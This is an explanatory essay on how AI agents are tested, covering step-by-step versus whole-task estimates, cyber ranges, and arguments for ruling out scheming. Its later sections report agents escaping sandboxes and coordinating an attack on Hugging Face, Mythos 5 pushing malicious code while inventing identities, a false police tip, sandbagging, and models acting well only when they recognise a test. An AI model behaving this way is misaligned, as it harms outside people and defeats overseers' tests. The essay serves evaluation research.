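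An agent that gets each of ten steps right 90 per cent of the time gets all ten right 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). If it notices and corrects half of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 95 per cent and it completes 60 per cent of tasks. A tester who marks a step as failed at the first wrong answer would therefore estimate a 35 per cent success rate for an agent that completes 60 per cent of tasks.

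Errors in the step rates compound too. Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. If weak elicitation leads them to measure only nine-tenths of the agent's true success rate at each step, their estimate for ten steps will be about a third of the true figure.

Testing each step separately is attractive because it needs few runs. Suppose a task has two steps and the agent succeeds at each 10 per cent of the time, so it completes the task 1 per cent of the time. In 100 runs of the whole task, the tester expects one success, and the standard error of the estimate is about 1 percentage point, as large as the rate itself. With 100 runs of each step, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) prove that splitting a task in this way never makes the estimate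 noisier, as long as the testers run each step as often as they would have run the whole task.

Testing the steps separately helps most when the agent always fails. Phuong and colleagues' "Implement paper" task had four milestones, and two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten runs at every milestone. The team reported an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task. Forty failed runs of the whole task would have lowered that limit only to about 9 per cent.

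### What a failed attempt costs the agent

That limit applies to one attempt at the whole task, but a real agent may keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the risk then depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. The paper uses the "Implement paper" record to calculate how many tries at individual milestones an agent can make before its chance of completing the task could exceed 1 per cent. The result is at least 169 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps the milestones it has passed.

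The risk also grows quickly if the agent can save its progress. If the success rate is the same at all four milestones, the highest rate compatible with the record is about 8.8 per cent. In 100 attempts, an agent with that rate would finish the task about 98 per cent of the time if it kept its progress, and about 0.6 per cent of the time if it had to start again after each failure. Software agents can often save their work, so testers need to know which case applies before they call such a record reassuring.

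The calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the prepared states, whatever has happened earlier in its attempt. This assumption can be false if the same cause affects success at several milestones. Suppose an agent finds a good strategy one time in ten and then passes all four milestones, but otherwise passes none. Tests that start afresh at each milestone would show a success rate of 10 per cent at each one. Multiplying these rates would give 1 in 10,000, although the agent completes the task one time in ten. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that their audit does not test this assumption.

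### Checking the estimates against known answers

For tasks that an agent can't complete even with milestones, Phuong and colleagues proposed a second method, "expert best-of-N". At each step the model writes several possible next actions, and the testers rank them by how probable the model considered each one. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that would make progress. The further down the expert has to go, the more help the agent has received, so the method treats a choice in position *i* as an event with probability

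1 / (*i* × (*i* + 1))

This is 1/2 for the first action on the list, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Multiplying the numbers from all the steps gives an estimate of how often the agent would succeed without the expert.

Højmark and colleagues checked both methods on ten tasks easy enough to measure directly. They ran each task from start to finish 100 times, and tested each milestone 100 times starting from runs that had passed the previous one. Six tasks used OpenAI's GPT-4o and four used GPT-3.5, both long superseded. Many of the tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. In one, the agent had to calculate how long a champion marathon runner would take to cover the distance to the Moon. The researchers chose tasks in which each step depends on the one before, which should suit the milestone method.

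When a run counted as successful only if the agent had submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order, the milestone estimates matched the measured rates on nine of the ten tasks. This confirms that the multiplication works when a task requires every milestone. When any run that ended with the right answer counted as successful, the measured rate was above the method's upper 97.5 per cent limit on seven of the ten. The table gives the results for five tasks, in per cent, with the averages for all ten calculated from the paper's figures.

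| Task | Milestones | Measured success | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit, run and re-edit a program | 2 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 5 | 79 | 39 | 0.4 |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 2 | 91 | 56 | 0.2 |
| Analyse food sales data | 2 | 95 | 77 | 5.5 |
| Double a number repeatedly | 8 | 96 | 95 | 0.4 |
| Average of all ten tasks | | 58 | 44 | 3 |

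The milestone method's estimates were too low because it counts only the route that the testers wrote down. An agent may do the steps in another order, or reach the final answer without submitting a correct answer at every stage. Højmark and colleagues expect the gap to widen on complicated tasks, which have more possible routes. In the program-editing task, the measured rate was 30 times the estimate. The agent succeeded in only three of 100 runs, but the method is meant for estimating rare successes.

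Expert best-of-N did much worse. Its estimates never rose above 14 per cent and had little relation to the measured rates. The cause is its formula, which gives a step a probability of only 1/2 even when the expert accepts the agent's first action. An agent that always gets the doubling task right would have its first action accepted at all eight steps, yet its estimated success rate would be 1/2⁸, or 0.4 per cent. Adding a trivial last step, such as printing "hello world", would halve the estimate again while barely changing the task.

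Multiplying step results understates an agent's ability to do a dangerous task, because the calculation leaves out other ways to succeed. This makes the agent look safer than it is. Multiplying component results could do the same for the smoke alarm by overstating its reliability, because that calculation left out failures at the interfaces.

### How success falls as tasks get longer

A tester could avoid listing the steps if success fell with a task's length in some regular way, since short tasks would then predict long ones. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, rates the length of a task by how long it takes a human. It reports the length at which an agent succeeds half the time as the agent's time horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work the task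 contains. Success would then fall like the radioactivity of a decaying element:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *S* is the success rate, *t* the length of the task and *h* the agent's time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a horizon of one hour would succeed at 25 per cent of two-hour tasks and 0.4 per cent of eight-hour ones. A chain of steps would produce this pattern if the agent had to get every step right and never recovered from a mistake.

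The formula fitted METR's results on 170 tasks about as well as METR's more complicated curve. It predicted that an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a third as long as its time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, and Ord considered the difference within the noise. Humans did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the formula predicts about 6 per cent at 12 hours, but they managed more than 20 per cent.

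In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the idea of a constant failure rate. A later analysis had added a second number, *k*, to the formula:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is the original formula. If *k* is below 1, failures become less frequent as the task goes on. The best-fitting values of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With *k* at 0.6, an agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 9 per cent of eight-hour tasks, rather than 0.4 per cent. But it would do worse on short tasks, reaching 99 per cent reliability only on those that take a human about 3 seconds, compared with 52 seconds under the original formula. Ord warns that METR's data aren't enough to determine the 99 per cent figure, because another curve that fits about as well gives a time 20 times longer.

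Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then showed that a curve like METR's can't be used to tell whether failures become less frequent within a task. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate on every task, but half of the tasks suit it (a half-life of four hours) and half don't (15 minutes). At one hour it succeeds at 84 per cent of the tasks that suit it and 6 per cent of the others, an average of 45 per cent. At two hours the average is 35 per cent, well above the 20 per cent (45 per cent squared) expected if the failure rate were the same on every task. The overall failure rate seems to fall because the agent fails most of the unsuitable tasks early, not because it fails less often as it works on a task.

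Repeated runs can separate the two explanations. If the failure rate within each task is constant, two runs of the same task are as likely to both succeed as one run is to succeed at a task twice as long. In the example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is the average of 0.84² and 0.06², which is also 35 per cent. If failures become less frequent as a task goes on, two successes are less likely than one success at the task twice as long, and if failures become more frequent, two successes are more likely.

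Zhao applied this to METR's published runs and found no evidence that failures become less frequent within a task for any model. For the five leading models in METR's earlier data set, the results suggested that failures become more frequent, although this rests on several assumptions that can't be checked with the data. Zhao also allows for a simpler explanation, that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs for it.

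For a tester, the differences between tasks may matter more than the shape of the curve. An agent often solves a given task every time or never. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83 per cent of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent. An average success rate over many short tasks is therefore weak evidence about one particular long task, even if the formula for the average is right.

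### Hacking skills and whole networks

The best comparison of steps with whole tasks comes from hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models narrow cyber tasks, which each test a single skill, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model has to attack from beginning to end. In the older ranges, experts arranged the weaknesses into a chain, so the steps were known in advance.

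Scores on the narrow tasks rose first. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models in 2023 that could do the work of an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and models in 2025 that began to complete tasks that usually require ten years of experience or more. Models took longer to finish the ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network. It has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

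Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of the narrow tasks that AISI rates as expert level. If each of the range's 32 steps had been that hard, and the model had had one try at each, it would have finished about once in 24,000 attempts. This comparison is unfair because many of the steps are surely easier. Finishing 3 attempts in 10 would take a success rate of about 96 per cent per step, while at 86 per cent the model would finish less than once in 100 attempts. No one could tell from a score of 73 per cent on hard, isolated tasks which of these two rates to expect in a network.

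Scores on the narrow tasks did carry some information about performance on the ranges. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent on the expert tasks, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it was the second model to finish The Last Ones. The trend in narrow scores also gave warning of faster progress. AISI uses these tasks to estimate a time horizon for hacking, and according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, it cut its estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

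But The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that by then the two models had saturated AISI's suite of narrow tests, which had too few hard tasks to measure how capable they were. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed both of AISI's ranges.

The same thing happened in tests by the security company Irregular. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that this OpenAI model solved 20 of 22 narrow challenges at least once. In scenarios that require a whole attack, it succeeded 59 per cent of the time, up from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester with only the narrow results would have known that the model was near the top of the scale, but would have had little idea how much further it could go.

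### The range that was supposed to last

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It had much stronger defences than the older ranges, and nobody had planted a route through it. The models started with no login credentials and had to recover a scrambled copy of an administrator's password from the most protected part of the network.

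On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardened cyber range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time and cost of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

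Some features of the test made the attack easier than it should have been. A mistake in a router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the machines in front of them. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and one of the main protections in Windows was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small and, unusually, used no cloud services. But AISI thinks better scaffolds, bigger budgets or a human guide could all improve the results, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI describing the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling".

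AISI could therefore tell from the narrow scores that hacking skills were rising quickly, but not when those skills would add up to a whole attack on a network like this one. It had more of those scores than almost anyone and still guessed wrong. Nor could anyone have listed and tested every step in advance, because nobody had planned the route. The models made progress by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

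### Ruling out a threat by one missing ability

If a harmful task requires several abilities and the agent lacks one, it can't complete the task, just as gas can't get through a pipe if one of the valves in series is tightly closed. Testers therefore don't have to estimate every step if they find one that the agent can't do.

This inference is logically valid even if the steps aren't independent, because the chance of succeeding at every step can't be higher than the chance of succeeding at the hardest one. If an agent evades its monitors in 1 attempt out of 100, at most 1 per cent of its attempts at any task that requires evasion can succeed. But this limit applies to each attempt, and in 100 independent attempts the agent would have a 63 per cent chance of evading the monitors at least once.

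In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind applied this reasoning to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. They tested two abilities they considered prerequisites. Stealth is the ability to work out how people oversee the model and get around that oversight. Situational awareness is the ability to reason about what the model is, where it is running and who controls it. They argued that a model that fails such tests almost certainly can't do severe harm by scheming. The models they tested did not show worrying levels of either ability, but those models are now more than a year old.

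The argument is attractive because a tester who can't tell whether a model has hidden aims may still be able to show that it could not act on them. The inference is valid, but it relies on four premises that could be false.

**Is the ability necessary?** A closed valve does not help if the gas can take another pipe. The missing ability must be needed for every way of causing the harm, not just the one the testers had in mind. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks for their strict order, but their agents often reached the right answer without meeting every milestone the testers had set. Whether scheming requires stealth depends on how closely people watch. If a company reads its agents' logs once a month, an agent that acts openly has weeks to do damage before anyone notices. The tests therefore have to assume a level of oversight, and the argument fails if the real level is lower.

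In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) add that testers can only check for routes they have thought of. Their example is a language model trained partly on genomic data, which might notice biological threats that human experts have missed.

A test of one step may not bring out a model's full ability. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of a common type of software flaw. A new scaffold, Project Naptime, raised the same model's success rate to 71 per cent in one attempt and 100 per cent with several. For an attack with three such steps, all independent, the 5 per cent rate would imply a 1 in 8,000 chance of success, and the 71 per cent rate more than 1 in 3. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish the minimum a model can do but not the maximum, because no principled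 method shows when testers have fully brought out its abilities.

They think the problem is more manageable for misuse by people. Testers then only have to get better performance from the model than attackers can, and they may have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training or the chance to fine-tune it for the dangerous task. These advantages disappear if someone steals or publishes the model's parameters. Testers have no similar standard to meet for a model that acts on its own, because it might use its abilities better than any tester did. Scheming belongs to this harder case. A model that narrowly fails a test might also learn what it lacks during a long task, from what it reads and tries, so failing by a wide margin is much better evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

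A model could fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is less of a concern in tests of stealth and situational awareness, because holding back unnoticed takes much of the ability being tested. The model would have to recognise the test, understand why failing is useful, and fail convincingly.

A weak model and a model skilled enough to look weak produce the same score, so a tester who sees a failure can't tell from that result alone which kind it is. Other evidence can help. If related abilities rise steadily across a series of models of increasing size, a sudden drop would be suspicious. Fine-tuning a model on correct answers may also force it to show what it can do, but as Barnett and Thiergart note, this works only where people can supply the correct answers. They can't do so for abilities beyond their own. The reasoning is therefore strongest for clearly weak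 models and weakens as models approach the level at which the tests matter most.

**Could something else supply what is missing?** When one model refused, Jones and colleagues' attacker used another that complied, and a missing prerequisite for scheming might be just as easy to supply. A model that can't work out how its developers monitor it might find the answer in a company document returned by its search tool, in its own standing instructions, or in a message from another agent. If the model was tested without tools or other agents, its failure doesn't show that it would also fail in a system that has both.

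Testers can deal with this by running the prerequisite tests on the model inside the scaffold it will have in use, with the same documents, tools and other agents. The test is then less of a component test, and they have to repeat it when any of those things change. They can instead tell the model in the test how the monitoring works and see whether it can evade the monitoring, which takes less work. If the model still fails, someone else giving it the same knowledge would not defeat the argument.

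### How long a failed test stays reassuring

Even when all four premises hold, they hold for one model at one time. Barnett and Thiergart describe how AI companies' safety policies rely on a buffer, meaning that a model shows warning signs before it becomes dangerous and is tested again soon enough to catch them. There is no buffer if the warning signs and the danger appear together, for example because a single improvement causes both. Better elicitation can do this even without a new model, by raising precursor test scores and the dangerous ability at the same time.

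In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra completed it in every run that finished, so no model in that comparison scored in between. If a developer had relied on Sol's failures as proof that its models could not break into a hardened network, the next model's results would have refuted that claim.

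## What do tests of the whole AI system miss?

AISI had to let GPT-6 Astra attack a hardened network to learn that it would get through. But an integrated test like this shouldn't be the final authority on a system, because it covers few situations, and when the system fails, the cause is often unclear. The system may also have changed by the time the results are ready. In July 2026, AI agents also attacked real companies and tried to deceive real people during tests.

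### One result, many possible causes

Thorough tests of AI take so much expert time that testers can try only a few situations. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which describes the institute's methods before February 2025, reports that experts who probe a model by hand usually try each scenario only once. One trial without a failure gives almost no information about how often a system fails, since at the usual confidence level the true failure rate could still be as high as 95 per cent. Larger test sets give more precise estimates, but as Barnett and Thiergart point out, a score mainly predicts how the model will do on more tasks from the same set, rather than on the tasks it will face in real use.

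A failed integrated test is good evidence that something is wrong, but it seldom shows what. If the smoke alarm stays silent when the electrician blows smoke into the detector, the fault could be in any of the three parts or at either interface. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) add in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that some behaviour appears only when agents and their operators work together, and that testers may be unable to trace it to any one component.

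One fault can also hide another. If the detector has a flat battery and also sends the wrong kind of signal, the first full test shows only that the alarm stays silent. The electrician has to test again with a fresh battery to discover the mismatch. A safeguard can also hide a fault. If the company's email filter catches every customer record, the whole system passes whether the agent refuses 99 per cent of improper requests or none of them. The company then doesn't learn how weak the agent is until the filter fails. A model's lack of skill can hide a fault too. A model that tries a harmful task but can't finish it passes the same test as one that refuses, and may fail after an upgrade.

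### Results that go out of date

AISI's early guidance suggests testing again when a developer updates a model, connects it to a new tool such as web search, or lets it read longer documents. It also suggests testing again when outsiders publish a better scaffold, even if the developer has changed nothing. But AISI's most intensive tests could take several weeks. If a company changes its assistant's instructions or tools every fortnight, the version being tested will be replaced before such a test ends.

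Outside testers often have less time than that. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some now get days instead of weeks before a release, and that they often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on its use.

An agent with a memory can change even when nobody updates it. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that stores information between sessions is no longer quite the system that testers examined. A customer's message in March could alter what the agent does in April. The agent may also start using sources, tools or other agents that were not part of the test. By contrast, a containment changes slowly, so Type A tests can be years apart.

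### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a known software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with one another or with the open internet, but the sandboxes shared a server from which the agents could install software packages.

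METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents, usually those with impossible tasks, found they could leave messages for one another on this server. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and agents broke into its production systems.

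OpenAI (2026) first explained the attack as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. Five weeks later, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring worked. This conclusion is also somewhat uncertain, because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts.

The test contributed to the agents' persistence. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the right text by a shortcut. They expected the scorer to reject it unless they had used the intended flaw, but OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not improve their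 scores.

OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package server, and these were ordinary component failures. The message board is closer to an interaction failure. As METR understands it, the makers of the server software did not design it to stop different users from communicating, so allowing this was not a fault in the server itself. But OpenAI's test depended on the server to keep the agents apart.

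### A test with the internet switched on

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs by seven models in a comparison of two cyber ranges. The agents did not need to escape, because the testers had given them internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. The testers also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

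A smaller test could easily have missed this behaviour. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 per cent). At that rate, a tester who ran GPT-5.6 Sol ten times would have had about a 75 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. On the live internet, one run can change the conditions of the next, so 43 runs may provide much less evidence than 43 independent trials.

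The cause of the behaviour was also hard to determine. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it appear that no permitted solution existed, which might explain why the agent looked for solutions outside the limits. But agents also broke the limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

AISI restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of what it had done so far and changed the summary's wording. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attacks were no less frequent when the summary stated that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. In Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time from one particular point, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

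Replays like these have some of the advantages of a component test, because the tester can change one sentence or one model and hold everything else fixed. But they are useful only once somebody knows which moment to replay, and these results came out almost three months after the incident. The gap between the models also shows that one model's result may not apply to another, even in the same scaffold and at the same point in the task.

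### Mistakes in the test equipment

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later counted four such incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

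In October Anthropic disclosed a wider set of cases, from ordinary tasks as well as hacking tests, which it considered much less serious. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes two of them. One model ran commands on a university's server after a public analysis tool returned an error. Another sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

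Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the suspension will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, and that it has moved some public tests offline or stopped using them. Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases when it tried them, but it already knew about those cases.

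Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people have lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out, a mistake let Anthropic's reach the internet, and AISI opened the connection on purpose. In his view, the common factor was that nobody was monitoring the agents. That is a fair criticism, and testers can add monitoring without making their tests less realistic. Monitoring doesn't fully solve the problem, though, because an agent can send a message to a real person before anyone has read its transcript.

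### Realism and harm

A Type A test is safe because engineers fill the building with ordinary air instead of radioactive gas. It is harder to find a safe substitute for an agent's access to the outside world. To learn whether an agent will attack strangers over the internet, testers have to give it internet access, which exposes those strangers if it does attack. Making the test more realistic therefore also makes it more likely to cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

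AISI first responded by planning finer controls on network access, hoping to keep the tests realistic. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reported that by October AISI had decided to run future evaluations without the internet. That protects the public, but it would also have hidden the behaviour that AISI discovered in July, since an agent with no connection can't send malicious code to anybody. Testers could build an imitation internet with simulated people, but this is expensive and a capable model might notice that it was fake.

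Testers also remove safeguards to learn the most a model can do, which matters if someone might steal the model or find a way around its filters. But this means that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not the system that OpenAI's customers use. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, a model's tendency to compromise computer infrastructure could fall by more than a factor of 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal scaffold and instructions. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made this estimate knowing what the monitors had to find.

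So an integrated test in the strict sense, with every safeguard in place, would probably have been much safer, but it would have shown less about what the model could do for a thief. A developer needs results from tests with and without safeguards, and the test without them most needs strong isolation and live monitoring.

Testing may come too late if it happens just before release. In a post quoted by Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal tests. He and some other evaluators want outside testing to begin during training.

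### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, matters most for tests of conduct. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it will misbehave. A model that recognises the second kind may behave well only because it is being tested. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers are then left trying to work out how a model that knows it is being watched would behave outside testing.

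Suppose a model recognises 99 per cent of its tests and always behaves well in those. If testers see no failures in 3,000 runs, the 3/*n* calculation puts the failure rate below 0.1 per cent. But the model takes the situation to be real in only about 30 of those runs, and 30 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 10 per cent. Testers would need a hundred times as many runs of the same kind to bring that down to 0.1 per cent, and they don't know what share of the tests the model recognises.

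Making tests more convincing may not work where it matters most. Vojta, in an online essay on the limits of testing strategic AI, asks what a capable model would do if its aims conflicted with its developer's and it knew roughly how developers run their tests. Without needing proof that a situation was real, it could behave well by default and estimate how hard the situation would have been to fake. A typed question about seizing a country's nuclear weapons takes a tester about a minute to write, so the model should assume that it is a test. Months of a company's internal research, all of it consistent and open to inspection, would take an outside tester far too much work to invent. If the model acts against its developer only in situations of the second kind, it passes every test that is practical to build.

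The argument is persuasive because important work needs a lot of real information, and a tester has to make every invented detail consistent with all the others, while the model needs to spot only a few oddities. But the argument is conditional, and Vojta does not claim that such a model is likely. Vojta offers the central step, that powerful models will often be in situations too hard to fake, as a conjecture without a formal proof. The difficulty of faking also depends on who is doing it. A developer can copy its own files and replay its own past projects, which is much easier than inventing a company.

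One possible countermeasure is to limit what the model can see, both in tests and in real use. If the limits applied only in tests, full access would be a sign that the situation was real. Vojta thinks consistent limits are worth trying but would often make the model useless for the work. Another proposal is to plant the typical flaws of tests in real deployments, so that the model can't recognize a test by its flaws. This covers only the flaws that the developers know about.

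Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake. AISI found that it often wrongly concluded in its reasoning that real targets were simulated, which gave it a reason to continue. It never concluded that a simulated target was real. When the researchers asked directly, it often agreed that going ahead would do harm, and then went ahead. AISI calls this motivated reasoning. A model like this is dangerous in a realistic test, and also in ordinary use if it mistakes a real task for an exercise. Telling a model that everything around it is simulated, as Anthropic's partner did, is therefore hazardous if the test is accidentally connected to real systems.

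### Where component tests do better

Component tests avoid some of these problems. A company can send 30,000 messages to an email filter in isolation without any of them reaching people outside, and it can repeat the test whenever the filter changes. Evaluation awareness is also not much of a concern for a simple filter that scores one message at a time, because it cannot tell who sent the message.

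The drawback is that these tests look less like real use. AISI's early guidance says that sets of automatically graded questions can cover many dangerous skills with little effort, but that testers should not draw strong conclusions from them alone. It recommends starting with quick automated tests, following worrying results with one or two weeks of closer work, and then, if necessary, spending several weeks with experts. This saves effort, but if the quick test misses a danger, the slower ones never happen. AISI called it an open question how far results from one level can replace those from the next.

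Running component tests in large numbers can also be unsafe. ExploitGym gave each agent one narrow task in its own sandbox, which looks like a component test. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and once some of them found the package server, the separate tests in effect became one large system that nobody had planned or tested.

### What guidance and law require

Singapore AISI advises, but does not require, evaluators to test the system. It says they should access the product as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory, and isolate it so that the test can't affect live services. It suggests reproducing the responses of outside tools, which is a practical compromise between realism and safety if the copies are accurate. It also says evaluators should decide in advance which failures are unacceptable however well the system does overall, and retest until those are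 gone. It recommends continued monitoring because behaviour can change after release.

Guidance from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office asks for tests of both the components and the whole system. It covers separate tests of the AI model, its integration into a larger system, how people work with it, and its performance in operations.

Richard and colleagues doubt that passing such stages is enough for AI agents in military command. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices, from component tests to monitoring in the field, and examined how test results are used to justify claims about the system in use. They found that agents weaken the assumptions behind this reasoning, for example that the system stays the same after testing and that results for the parts carry over to the whole. They conclude that the record doesn't support broad claims about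 how a whole system will behave, but could support narrower ones, such as that it works within a defined type of mission. They recommend gathering evidence about the model, the agent and the deployed system, attaching an expiry condition to test evidence, and naming an owner for whatever uncertainty remains.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to test those systems against preset measures and thresholds before putting them on the market. The Act also allows trials of some of these systems in real-world conditions if, among other conditions, people can reverse or disregard the systems' decisions. That requirement is easier to meet for a hiring tool than for an agent that can send code to strangers.

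The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classifies as posing systemic risk, to evaluate those models, including with adversarial tests. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The code calls for something closer to a system test, in which the model has scaffolding and tools like those it is expected to have in use. But the model's developer still does the testing, with a stand-in for products that other companies will build. If one of those companies turns the model into an agent for a purpose outside the high-risk categories, the Act's testing rules do not require anyone to test the finished agent.
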